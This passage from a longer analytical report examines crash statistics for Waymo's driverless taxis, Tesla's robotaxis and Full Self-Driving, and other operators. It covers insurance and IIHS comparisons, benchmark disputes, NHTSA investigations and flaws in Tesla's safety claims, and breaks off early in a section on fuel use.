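The same group sorted crashes into eleven types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Compared with the human benchmarks, crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85% lower, injury crashes at intersections 96% lower and those with pedestrians 92% lower, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

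Waymo's later updates put the reduction in serious crashes at 92% after 170 million miles (Waymo (2026), in March) and 94% after 220 million (Waymo (2026), in June). Each total includes the earlier miles, so the two figures aren't independent. Subtracting one update from the next isolates the newest miles. Between the June update and the next one, the estimated number of injury crashes avoided rose from 707 to 841. If Waymo's method did not change, the reduction in injury crashes over those roughly 50 million miles was between 80% and 86%, depending on how Waymo rounded its figures. Recent software therefore seems to perform about as well as older versions.

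Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police or federal crash reports. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers from the same postcodes. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for injury. Jang describes the second, which covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury.

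People make liability claims against whoever they think is responsible. If a driver hits a Waymo from behind at a red light, the claim is normally against that driver, so claims come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do. This may partly explain why property-damage claims fell much further than police-recorded crashes. But Waymo helped write both studies, and outsiders can't easily obtain the claims to repeat the work.

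### An outside count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at IIHS, made their own count of crashes in *Rise of the machines*. They read the written account of each crash in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car.

| Stage | Number left |
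|---|---|
| Federal records | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicates and updates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation on, and a usable account | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would have reported, or might have | 159 |
| Waymo's share of these | 89 |
| Waymo crashes with no human driver in the car | 64 |

The three researchers accepted a classification if at least two of them agreed, and settled the remaining cases by discussion. They counted the 79 doubtful crashes as reportable, which raises the driverless crash rate. The federal records list police involvement in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of those they rejected. They infer that their method is conservative. But they rejected 577 crashes, so counting only the crashes with police involvement, across all three groups, would give about 180 instead of 159.

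Waymo's cars had 64 crashes over 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, based on 14 Waymo crashes. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd found a similar reduction of 64% for the earlier cars from Google's self-driving project.

The results by city vary widely.

| City | Waymo crashes | Miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
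|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

IIHS gives the Austin figure as 4% in its news release. The difference from the human rate is meaningless whichever figure is used, because two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. San Francisco's 25 crashes are better evidence, but the interval still runs from a 4% reduction to a 58% reduction.

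Teoh's team could also separate the two kinds of rear-end crash. Waymo's taxis ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of the taxis 40% less often than they did with human-driven cars, but there were only 13 such crashes, so that difference could be chance. Collisions with cyclists were the only type that the taxis had more often than human drivers, by 19%. That result is based on three crashes, and Waymo's longer record has 9 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65.

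Some of the drop in injuries in the study may come from Waymo's cars driving on slower streets. Nearly half of their crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes the mileage by speed limit needed to check this.

### Why the results for San Francisco differ

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The comparable IIHS figure is 76%, as its 35% figure covers all reportable crashes. Waymo's stricter counting of its own crashes can't explain the remaining gap, because it would make the reduction look smaller. Waymo counts any alleged injury and gets 0.67 crashes per million miles, more than double the 0.31 that Teoh and colleagues found.

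The disagreement is about how often human drivers crash. The table compares the two benchmarks for injury crashes per million miles, after removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

| City | Waymo's benchmark, uncorrected | IIHS benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two benchmarks are nearly identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, although the researchers worked separately and used different years. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high. Teoh's team covered the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay. Waymo drove roughly within the city itself during the study period, and its benchmark gives most weight to the neighbourhoods where it drove most.

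The IIHS benchmark for San Francisco also relies on a questionable estimate of human mileage. The estimate jumped by 29% in 2024 while the number of crashes fell slightly, and Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. If the estimate had stayed at its 2023 level, Waymo's rate for 2024 would have been 46% below the human one instead of 31%.

Waymo's benchmark is the better match for the streets its taxis used. It also strongly affects the overall result, because San Francisco accounts for about 59% of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided. If Waymo used the lower IIHS rate for San Francisco, corrected for unreported injuries, the reduction in injury crashes there would fall from 90% to 64%, and the reduction across all five areas would fall from 82% to 71%.

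### Comparing crash types without mileage

In the November 2026 study of crash types, Jang compared 828 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-recorded crashes, focusing on crashes in which the automated car had no driver inside.

Two types were much rarer among the driverless crashes whichever definitions Jang used. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across the path of an oncoming one had 0.23 to 0.46 times the share they have among human crashes. For crashes involving a single vehicle, the figure was 0.19 to 0.56. A low share means that a type fell by more than crashes in general:

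share ratio = (rate ratio for that type) / (rate ratio for all crashes)

Waymo's own figures fit this pattern. Its cars had injury crashes at intersections at 4% of the human rate, and injury crashes overall at 18%. Intersection crashes should therefore make up a share of Waymo's injury crashes that is about 22% of the share for human drivers.

Jang also estimated how often vehicles struck and were struck in rear-end crashes. In the human sample, the two were equally common. The automated cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. Without Waymo the ratio was one to seven, but the interval was very wide. Jang found no sign that the automated cars were being hit from behind because they braked sharply, since they were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes and the human-driven cars in 65%.

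The finding about turns is less certain than the one about single-vehicle crashes, because a language model sorted the crashes by type and the federal data do not independently record which ones involved a turn across traffic. An earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding also seems to conflict with the finding about turns. It found that accidents were about twice as likely for automated cars when turning, and five times as likely at dawn or dusk. But its sample mixed driverless cars with driver assistance, so the two results are hard to compare.

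### Cruise, Zoox and other operators

Teoh's team judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes reportable, nearly all of which happened in 2023. A larger share of Cruise's crashes than of Waymo's were serious enough to report (35% against 18%), and a larger share were collisions in which one vehicle hit the side of another.

The study gives no crash rate for Cruise, but the company's cars had driven just over five million miles when it stopped driverless service, which works out to roughly 8 reportable crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 1.56, and the rate for human drivers across the wider area was 2.40. The comparison with human drivers is probably unfair to Cruise, because they also crash more on the dense city streets where Cruise mostly drove. The comparison with Waymo is fairer, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024),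 by Chen and Shladover, also puts Cruise's driverless crash rate in San Francisco above Waymo's, though it covers only about a million Waymo miles and three-quarters of a million Cruise miles. Both results are reasons not to treat Waymo's record as evidence about driverless cars in general.

Zoox's 10 reportable crashes are even less informative. The study lists none of them as driverless, so people were supervising the cars at the time. Zoox has since opened a service in Las Vegas but has not published its mileage.

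In May 2026 NHTSA also began investigating Avride, which runs automated cars in Dallas and Austin, over 16 crashes, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. All 16 happened with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Some cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to stop for stationary ones. Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August. The company says its incidents have become less frequent relative to its mileage, but nobody can check this without the mileage figures.

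The Standing General Order doesn't cover the Chinese fleets' driving in China. To compare Baidu's taxis with human drivers, researchers would need a complete count of the taxis' crashes, the number of miles they drove without a driver, and a human crash rate for the same streets.

### Do Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as people?

In February 2026, Fortune ran a headline saying that Tesla's robotaxis were four times worse at driving than humans. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, counted 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin. Tesla says an average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, or about 3.5 collisions in 800,000 miles.

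The two numbers cover different events. Tesla's 14 crashes come from federal reports, which include contacts too slight for most people to report. Two cars backed into objects, one at 1 mph and the other at 2 mph. A third collided with a bus while stationary. Other crashes were more serious. One car drove straight into a fixed object at 17 mph, and Tesla amended its report on a July 2025 crash to add that someone had gone to hospital. At the time, Tesla withheld the written account of every crash, so outsiders could not sort the crashes as Teoh's team had done.

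The mileage is also uncertain. The estimate is based on paid miles, and adding miles driven without a paying passenger would lower the crash rate. But these cars had safety monitors until late January, so the record may not include mistakes that a monitor caught.

A fairer test estimates how many of the crashes a person would have reported. That share was 22% for all companies in the IIHS study and 35% for Cruise. The table applies both shares to the first 14 crashes and to Tesla's later driverless crashes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted the later crashes from federal filings.

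| Group | Crashes filed | Miles | Filed per million miles | Reportable per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla with monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 0.8 million | 17.5 | 3.9 to 6.1 (estimate) |
| Tesla without monitors, to September 2026 | 24 | nearly 2 million | about 12 | 2.6 to 4.2 (estimate) |
| Waymo driverless, 2021 to 2024 | 372 | 50 million | 7.4 | 1.3 |
| Human drivers in Austin, 2024 | | | | 3.5 |

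On these estimates, Tesla's driverless cars crash about as often as people do. The filings don't support the claim that they are four times worse, but they don't show that the cars are safer than people. Only five to eight of the 24 crashes would count as reportable, so the true rate could be well above or below the human one. Tesla does look worse than Waymo, because it filed more crashes per mile even though the 2025 change to the federal order had raised the damage threshold for reporting.

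Motorhead counted 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. A larger fleet may explain some of that increase. The filings also use the word "crash" loosely. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a car driving over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph, after which a passenger reported seeking medical care.

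A remote employee was driving in five of the 43 crashes, and had usually taken control after the car stopped or got stuck. It's fair to count these crashes in the service's record, but they don't show how the network drives. Motorhead looked at more than 2,700 Waymo and Zoox reports and found no crash in which a remote employee was driving.

Tesla's purpose-built taxi, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals. It began carrying paying passengers in Austin on September 3, 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Two months later, Cybercabs had been in eight crashes, as Loynds noted in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026). Four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and the two that injured people happened at higher speeds during tests with a driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk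 İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The crash rate can't be calculated without the Cybercab's mileage.

### Deaths and the most serious injuries

Teoh's team found no fatal crashes involving any company's driverless or supervised test cars in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo reports three crashes with a serious injury or death through June 2026, but its safety page doesn't separate deaths from injuries.

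A man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, police said (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The crash is not in Waymo's current comparison, which ends in June and leaves out Dallas.

Other recent filings describe crashes that another driver started. In Los Angeles in July, a car hit a pedestrian, crossed the centre line and struck a Waymo (The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*). In September, an SUV on the wrong side of another Los Angeles street ran head-on into a Waymo that was slowing down (The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). In October, a speeding car in Atlanta hit an SUV and then a stationary Waymo (The Machine Record). These entries rely on Waymo's own accounts, though Los Angeles police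 also confirmed a critical injury in the July crash.

These three crashes could double Waymo's count of serious crashes in the five areas, if police reports confirm the injuries. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 15 serious crashes in those four months. Adding three crashes to Waymo's record and 15 to the benchmark would lower the overall reduction from 95% to about 92%. The three crashes also show why a taxi that was never at fault would still be in some serious crashes.

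### What critics dispute

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated cars, objects to the claim that the taxis are already saving lives. When he wrote, Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week. He calculated that at that pace the company would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. Waymo now gives about ten times as many rides, so the same calculation yields about two years. His main point still stands, because the miles driven so far can't establish a lower death rate. Waymo accepts this, but argues that its cars avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving, which is a reason to expect fewer deaths.

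*We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) makes a broader objection, as its title states. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that Waymo's rate of serious injuries is about a tenth that of human drivers. It concedes that analysis from outside the company would be more credible, but quotes the response that Waymo's data are open and "no one else has picked up the baton".

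IIHS did so six months after Zipper's article appeared. Its researchers judged the crashes and built the human benchmark without using Waymo's method, and still found a large reduction. But they relied on Waymo for the mileage and the written accounts of crashes, so an error in those would affect both studies. An independent audit of the mileage would therefore be more useful than another analysis of the same files. Zipper's title is too sceptical about injury crashes in the cities studied, but it is right about deaths and about companies other than Waymo.

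Crash statistics also omit harm that happens without a collision, such as when a delayed ambulance harms a patient. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin (*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, 2026). Waymo points out that its figures do include any crash in which a vehicle hits a taxi that has stopped in the road.

The record is also little help in judging how the taxis would do on freeways or in snow. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' recorded crashes happened in the areas IIHS studied, and the five areas it covers get hardly any snow.

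## What do the safety figures for supervised systems show?

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where Tesla owners do most of their supervised driving. Tesla says its customers have covered more than 6.5 billion miles with Full Self-Driving switched on, and it has claimed that the system is seven or even ten times safer than a human driver. But a human driver was supposed to be watching the road and correcting the software's mistakes during all of those miles.

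### One crash rate for a driver and a machine

Let *s* be the number of dangerous mistakes the software makes per mile, and *c* the share of them that the driver corrects in time. Let *o* be the rate of crashes that neither could have prevented, such as being hit from behind at a red light. The crash rate with the system on is then

*r* = *s*(1 − *c*) + *o*

A crash count gives only *r*. Good software with an inattentive driver can have the same crash rate as poor software with an alert one, so better software doesn't always make the car safer. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring *o*, that the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver corrects 999 out of 1,000. They crash once every million miles. An update then cuts the mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver gets used to seeing fewer mistakes, pays less attention and corrects only 98 out of 100.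 They now crash twice as often, once every 500,000 miles.

Two former Tesla employees who labelled its video told Reuters about clips in which drivers took over at the last second because the software had failed to recognise pedestrians in a crosswalk. Reuters did not see the videos. If their accounts are right, Tesla's crash count leaves out cases in which the software would have hit someone if the driver had not intervened.

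### Easy miles

Drivers also decide when to switch the system on. Suppose a fifth of all driving is in difficult conditions, such as fog or heavy traffic, and that people crash five times per million miles in those conditions and once per million miles otherwise. Their average is 1.8 crashes per million miles. If they use the system for only a small part of their driving, and only in easy conditions, the rate with the system on will be 1.0, which is 44% below their average even if the system never prevents a crash.

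Drivers do seem to choose this way. Reuters cites research showing that they often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic, where it feels unsafe. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, mentions reports that Full Self-Driving turns off in sun glare, which makes driving harder for people too. The human then drives the harder stretch, and any crash there may count against manual driving.

The type of road has a similar effect, which can be measured from Tesla's own data. The table uses North American figures for January to October 2025 from Tesla's application for European approval. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. Arterials are main through roads, and urban collectors are the busier streets within a town.

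| Road | Major collisions per million miles, driven by hand | Share of miles driven by hand | Share of miles with the system on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.21 | 46% | 63% |
| Arterial | 0.46 | 10% | 11% |
| Urban collector | 0.76 | 33% | 22% |
| Local street | 1.00 | 11% | 4% |

People driving these Teslas by hand had 0.51 major collisions per million miles overall. If they had driven by hand on the same mix of road types as the system's users, their rate would have been 0.39, or 22% lower. Their rate on highways alone was 58% below the overall rate. A highway-only system that prevented no crashes would therefore seem to go 2.4 times as far between major collisions as driving by hand overall. This matters for Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, which was meant only for highways.

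### How ten times became three

Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, made the claim of "10x" in July 2025. Reuters found in 2026 that the figure compared two different kinds of crash. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off. For human drivers, it used federal data on crashes after which a truck towed a vehicle away, and many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. If *a* is the rate of airbag crashes and *t* the rate of tow-away crashes, Tesla's comparison was

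*t*(all cars) / *a*(Tesla) = [*a*(all cars) / *a*(Tesla)] × [*t*(all cars) / *a*(all cars)]

The first bracket is the comparison Tesla should have made. The second is the number of tow-away crashes per airbag crash among all cars, which is about three. The same mistake would multiply any carmaker's result by that number.

The federal data also covered airbag crashes, so the mistake was avoidable. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation for Reuters. He found that Teslas using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving went about three times as far between airbag crashes as the average car. Two other researchers checked his work. Benedetti warned that even this result doesn't mean the system is three times safer, because the comparison still has other problems.

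In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation and lowered its claim to about seven times safer, or 85% fewer crashes. It still compared its own crashes that deployed airbags with other cars' crashes that required a tow. If that mismatch still inflates the result threefold, the corrected figure would be about 2.3 times safer.

### Old cars and missing crashes

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, according to data that Reuters cites. Tesla's European application gives a rough idea of how much this difference matters. When people drove without Full Self-Driving, early Teslas that lacked features such as automatic emergency braking had 1.18 major collisions per million miles, while later Teslas had 0.51, or 57% fewer.

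That estimate may be too high for cars in general, since it rests on only 189 collisions in the early cars. The insurance claims in Swiss Re's study of Waymo implied a reduction of about 20% for newer cars. Koopman also doubts Tesla's claim that its early cars represent the average American car. Away from highways, those early Teslas went 776,000 miles between major collisions, while the average car went 505,000. Their owners may drive more carefully or on safer streets, or Tesla may miss some of their crashes.

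Koopman proposes instead to compare Full Self-Driving with modern Teslas that people drive by hand. According to Tesla's November figures for highways, cars using the system went 8.9 million miles between major collisions. That is 5.9 times the 1.5 million miles Tesla gave for the average American car, but only 1.8 times the 5 million for a modern Tesla with the system off.

Tesla also misses some crashes. It attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on within the five seconds before the crash, whereas federal rules require a report if it was on within the 30 seconds before. Koopman points out that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. The longer window is better for finding faults, though it will also include some crashes in which the system played no part.

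Tesla's count also depends on the damaged car sending its data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data because the damage was so severe. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated this problem and the five-second window. Lost data make Teslas look better against the national average, because police still record those crashes. The problem should largely cancel out in a comparison between Teslas, since a hand-driven one can lose its data too. The five-second window doesn't cancel out, because if a driver takes over and crashes ten seconds later, the crash counts against manual driving instead of the system.

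Tesla has also said the system could save more than 32,000 lives a year, which is about 82% of American road deaths in 2024. The researchers Reuters consulted called the figure meaningless. It is based on Teslas replacing every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and on each being at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces. Koopman notes that Tesla doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths.

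### Teslas compared with Teslas

Tesla's best evidence is the comparison in its European application, which avoids several of these problems. Tesla compares cars using Full Self-Driving with hand-driven Teslas that have modern safety features, separately for each type of road. It gives the number of collisions and miles, and says it spent months validating and auditing the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Tesla counts a collision as minor if it changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h without setting off an airbag.

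| Road | Major collisions with the system on | Miles with the system on (millions) | Major collision rate relative to manual driving (95% interval) | Minor collision rate relative to manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 1,206 | 0.55 (0.46 to 0.66) | 0.48 |
| Arterial | 29 | 201 | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.45) | 0.41 |
| Urban collector | 162 | 423 | 0.50 (0.43 to 0.59) | 0.48 |
| Local street | 49 | 82 | 0.60 (0.45 to 0.79) | 0.52 |

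Across all roads combined, cars using the system had 61% fewer major collisions per mile. If their miles had followed the same mix of roads as manual driving, the reduction would have been 48%. That would be a large benefit if the system caused it.

Tesla doesn't claim to have shown that. It describes the results as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment", and lists four things the comparison could not control for: traffic, weather and road surface, time of day, and how complicated the driving was. Drivers are most likely to take over when these make driving difficult. In the earlier example, avoiding all difficult driving made a useless system look 44% safer, which is close to Tesla's 48%. Real drivers probably don't avoid difficult conditions so completely, but other biases could add to the effect.

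The cars in the two groups may still differ in age. The Full Self-Driving group includes only cars with Hardware 4, the computer in Tesla's newer models, while the manual group seems to include any Tesla with modern safety features. The five-second window may also affect the comparison, because a crash counts as manual if the system was last on more than five seconds earlier. To cancel the 48% reduction, about 340 of the major collisions counted as manual would have to belong to the system, spread across the roads in the same proportions as the 382 already attributed to it. That seems too many for the window alone to explain the result, but Tesla hasn't published the number of crashes that happened between five and 30 seconds after the system was last on.

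Based on the application, switching on the system is unlikely to greatly increase airbag crashes for the people who now use it, in the places where they use it. It probably reduces them somewhat, though by less than half. Koopman was more sceptical about the November figures, and thought a fair comparison might even show that the system was more dangerous. The road-by-road data, which go beyond what Tesla published then, make that less likely but don't rule it out.

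Tesla also compared the system's lane changes with manual ones in cars with the same hardware whose owners had enabled Full Self-Driving, which removes most differences between cars and owners. On highways, the system's 163 million lane changes led to 8 minor collisions, and 106 million manual ones led to 528. That is 99% fewer per lane change, compared with 52% fewer minor highway collisions per mile. The system may be especially good at changing lanes, but drivers may also take over when a lane change looks risky, and the lane change then counts as manual.

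Tesla also argues that the system is getting safer. Between 2024 and 2025, its rate of major collisions fell by about 40% on each type of road except highways, but only the fall on urban collectors was too large to attribute to chance. On highways the rate rose by 17%, which could easily be due to chance.

The European tests provide less evidence of safety. Tesla's own test drivers covered 793,000 miles with the system on in eight countries and had no collision that Tesla blamed on the system. At North American rates, people driving Teslas by hand would have had about 1.6 major or minor collisions on average over that distance, with about a one-in-five chance of having none. In separate tests on fixed routes, the system passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and had no safety-critical events, but about 77 failures are too many for a car without a driver.

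### What insurance records can show

Insurers can avoid the problem of easy miles by counting all the crashes of cars that have a system, whether or not it was on. If the system prevents crashes, those cars should have fewer in total than similar cars without it.

Koopman reports that IIHS regards features like Full Self-Driving as conveniences, not safety features, and that Tesla's insurance losses are unremarkable in its data. This is a useful warning against claims of a sevenfold improvement in the car as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about the software. Full Self-Driving accounted for only about 7% of the miles in Tesla's comparison, mostly on safer roads. Even if it halved major collisions on those miles, total major collisions in the comparison would fall by less than 3%. Differences in repair costs or owners could easily hide a change that small.

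Koopman cites General Motors' claim that its supervised system, Super Cruise, has had no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles. That claim leaves out crashes blamed on someone else, so it can't be compared with Tesla's figures, which count crashes regardless of fault.

### Are the drivers watching?

The benefit of supervision depends on *c*, the share of mistakes that the driver corrects. Tesla monitors drivers with a cabin camera. If they stay inattentive, the car warns them with increasing urgency and eventually slows to a stop.

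Tesla says this keeps drivers alert. Over two months in late 2025, the cars made 513 million lane changes with the system on. In 0.6% of these, or about 3 million, the car had prompted the driver to look at the road within the previous seven seconds. In Europe, Tesla is asking regulators to let the car begin a lane change even when it has detected that the driver is inattentive.

Tesla also recorded where its European test drivers looked before changing lanes. In right-hand lane changes, 91.8% made at least one relevant check with the system on, compared with 81.4% when driving by hand. In left-hand lane changes, the figures were 92.4% and 90.7%. However, looking at the car's screen counted as a check, and the drivers were trained staff. Tesla says drives by people without such training gave consistent results.

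A third measure was fatigue. On American highways, the cabin camera detected signs of tiredness 0.44 times per 1,000 miles with the system on and 1.34 times without it. The sample with the system on covered 1.6 million miles, about 0.1% of the system's highway miles in the main comparison. Less tiring driving would be a benefit, but a driver can look awake while thinking about something else.

None of these figures gives *c*. To measure it, researchers would have to let ordinary drivers get used to the system, then make the system err on a test track or in a simulator and time the drivers' responses. Gaze data can support such an experiment but can't replace it.

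Tesla's statements may also affect how closely drivers watch. In November 2025, Elon Musk told shareholders that the company would soon "allow you to text and drive, essentially", once it had looked at the safety statistics. Six months later it still hadn't, according to Reuters, and it continued to require active supervision on its website. If a driver believes the sevenfold claim and watches less closely, *c* falls. Koopman adds that there are many anecdotal reports of drunk people relying on the system to drive them.

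### Red lights and poor visibility

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. The main question is whether some mistakes come too suddenly for even an attentive driver to correct. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction against a red light. Some cars had stopped fully for the light and then moved off. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action on the problem.

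When a car pulls away from a red light, the driver has little time to react. If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and the driver takes two seconds to brake, it moves 4 metres before the driver brakes. The driver also has no reason to expect the movement, since the car had stopped for the light.

NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) in December. In January, Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some answers to February 23. Reuters reported in May that the investigation was still active, and no upgrade or closure has been reported since.

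The investigation into poor visibility, which covers the nine incidents in fog, glare and similar conditions, one of them fatal, has gone further. Tesla's system is supposed to detect when its cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the problem or warn the driver until immediately before impact. In further crashes identified from Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

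The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA the following June and began work on an update the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA said in March 2026 that it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also believes that Tesla may have reported too few of these crashes because of limits in its internal data.

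That month, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles (KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*). This step usually comes before a recall (Electrek, *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*).

An older investigation into Teslas hitting emergency vehicles led to a 2023 recall of Autopilot. Tesla changed the software to detect inattentive drivers better, and NHTSA is still examining whether the change was enough.

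### Fatal crashes with the system "engaged"

In the autumn of 2026, journalists linked several deaths to Tesla's driver assistance by matching local crash reports with Tesla's federal filings. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) described a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, that killed an 82-year-old man. On August 22, another Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway, hit a tree and struck an SUV head-on, killing the SUV's driver. Police reported that the Tesla's driver had lost control, but *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had marked the system's status as "Verified Engaged". In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more cases.

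A system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. Early reports said the car was using driver assistance, and NHTSA opened a special investigation, one of nearly 50 into such Tesla crashes since 2016 (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). In July, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). NHTSA was still investigating at that point (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026).

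The New Jersey crashes could have a similar explanation, or the system could have steered the car off the highway or missed the stop sign. Outsiders can't tell which, because Tesla redacts details from its federal reports.

These deaths also do not show that the system is more dangerous than ordinary driving. At the national rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be about 23 deaths over the 1.9 billion miles in Tesla's comparison. The expected number is lower for new cars that spend most of their time on highways, and the five crashes may not be the full count. Calculating a fatality rate would require a complete list of deaths and the matching mileage for each system.

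### The verdict and the marketing ruling

In 2025 Tesla lost a $243 million verdict over a Florida crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. Tesla had appealed by May 2026, according to Reuters, and it has settled several similar cases on undisclosed terms. Koopman notes that Tesla said in the Florida case that it did not have a crash report that the car had sent. This is another reason for caution about statistics that depend on Tesla's own records.

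In December 2025, a California judge ruled that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the ruling that using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" broke state law, according to a summary in Feedbagel's *Federal Safety Agency Investigates Tesla Full Self-Driving Over Traffic Violations*. The ruling is about how Tesla describes the systems and doesn't address how often they crash.

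No federal agency has publicly ruled on the sevenfold and tenfold claims. NHTSA referred Reuters' questions about them to the Federal Trade Commission, which handles misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment, and as of May 2026 it had taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

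## Would self-driving cars use less fuel?

The claim that self-driving cars save fuel has less evidence behind it than Tesla's safety claims, which are at least based on miles its customers drove. No company appears to have published measurements of a driverless fleet's energy use per mile, so most of the evidence comes from small trials, official ratings and models.

The total energy that cars use is

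*E* = *e* × *m*

where *e* is the energy per mile and *m* is the number of miles. Smoother driving, close following and smaller cars would lower *e*, while onboard computers, sensors and higher speeds would raise it. Extra trips and empty taxis raise *m*. Because the factors multiply, a 20% cut in energy per mile combined with 30% more travel gives 0.8 × 1.3, or 4% more energy than before. To get emissions, Wadud, MacKenzie and Leiby (2016), in *Help or hindrance?*, also multiply by the carbon content of the fuel, which matters when the cars are electric.

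### Smoother driving

A car that brakes to a stop loses the kinetic energy it gained getting up to speed, which is half its mass times its speed squared. For a car of 1,400 kilograms at 12 metres per second, that is about 28 watt-hours (Wh). If it stops twice in every mile, ordinary brakes turn about 56 Wh per mile into heat. A car that detects a red light early and coasts towards it loses less energy to braking.

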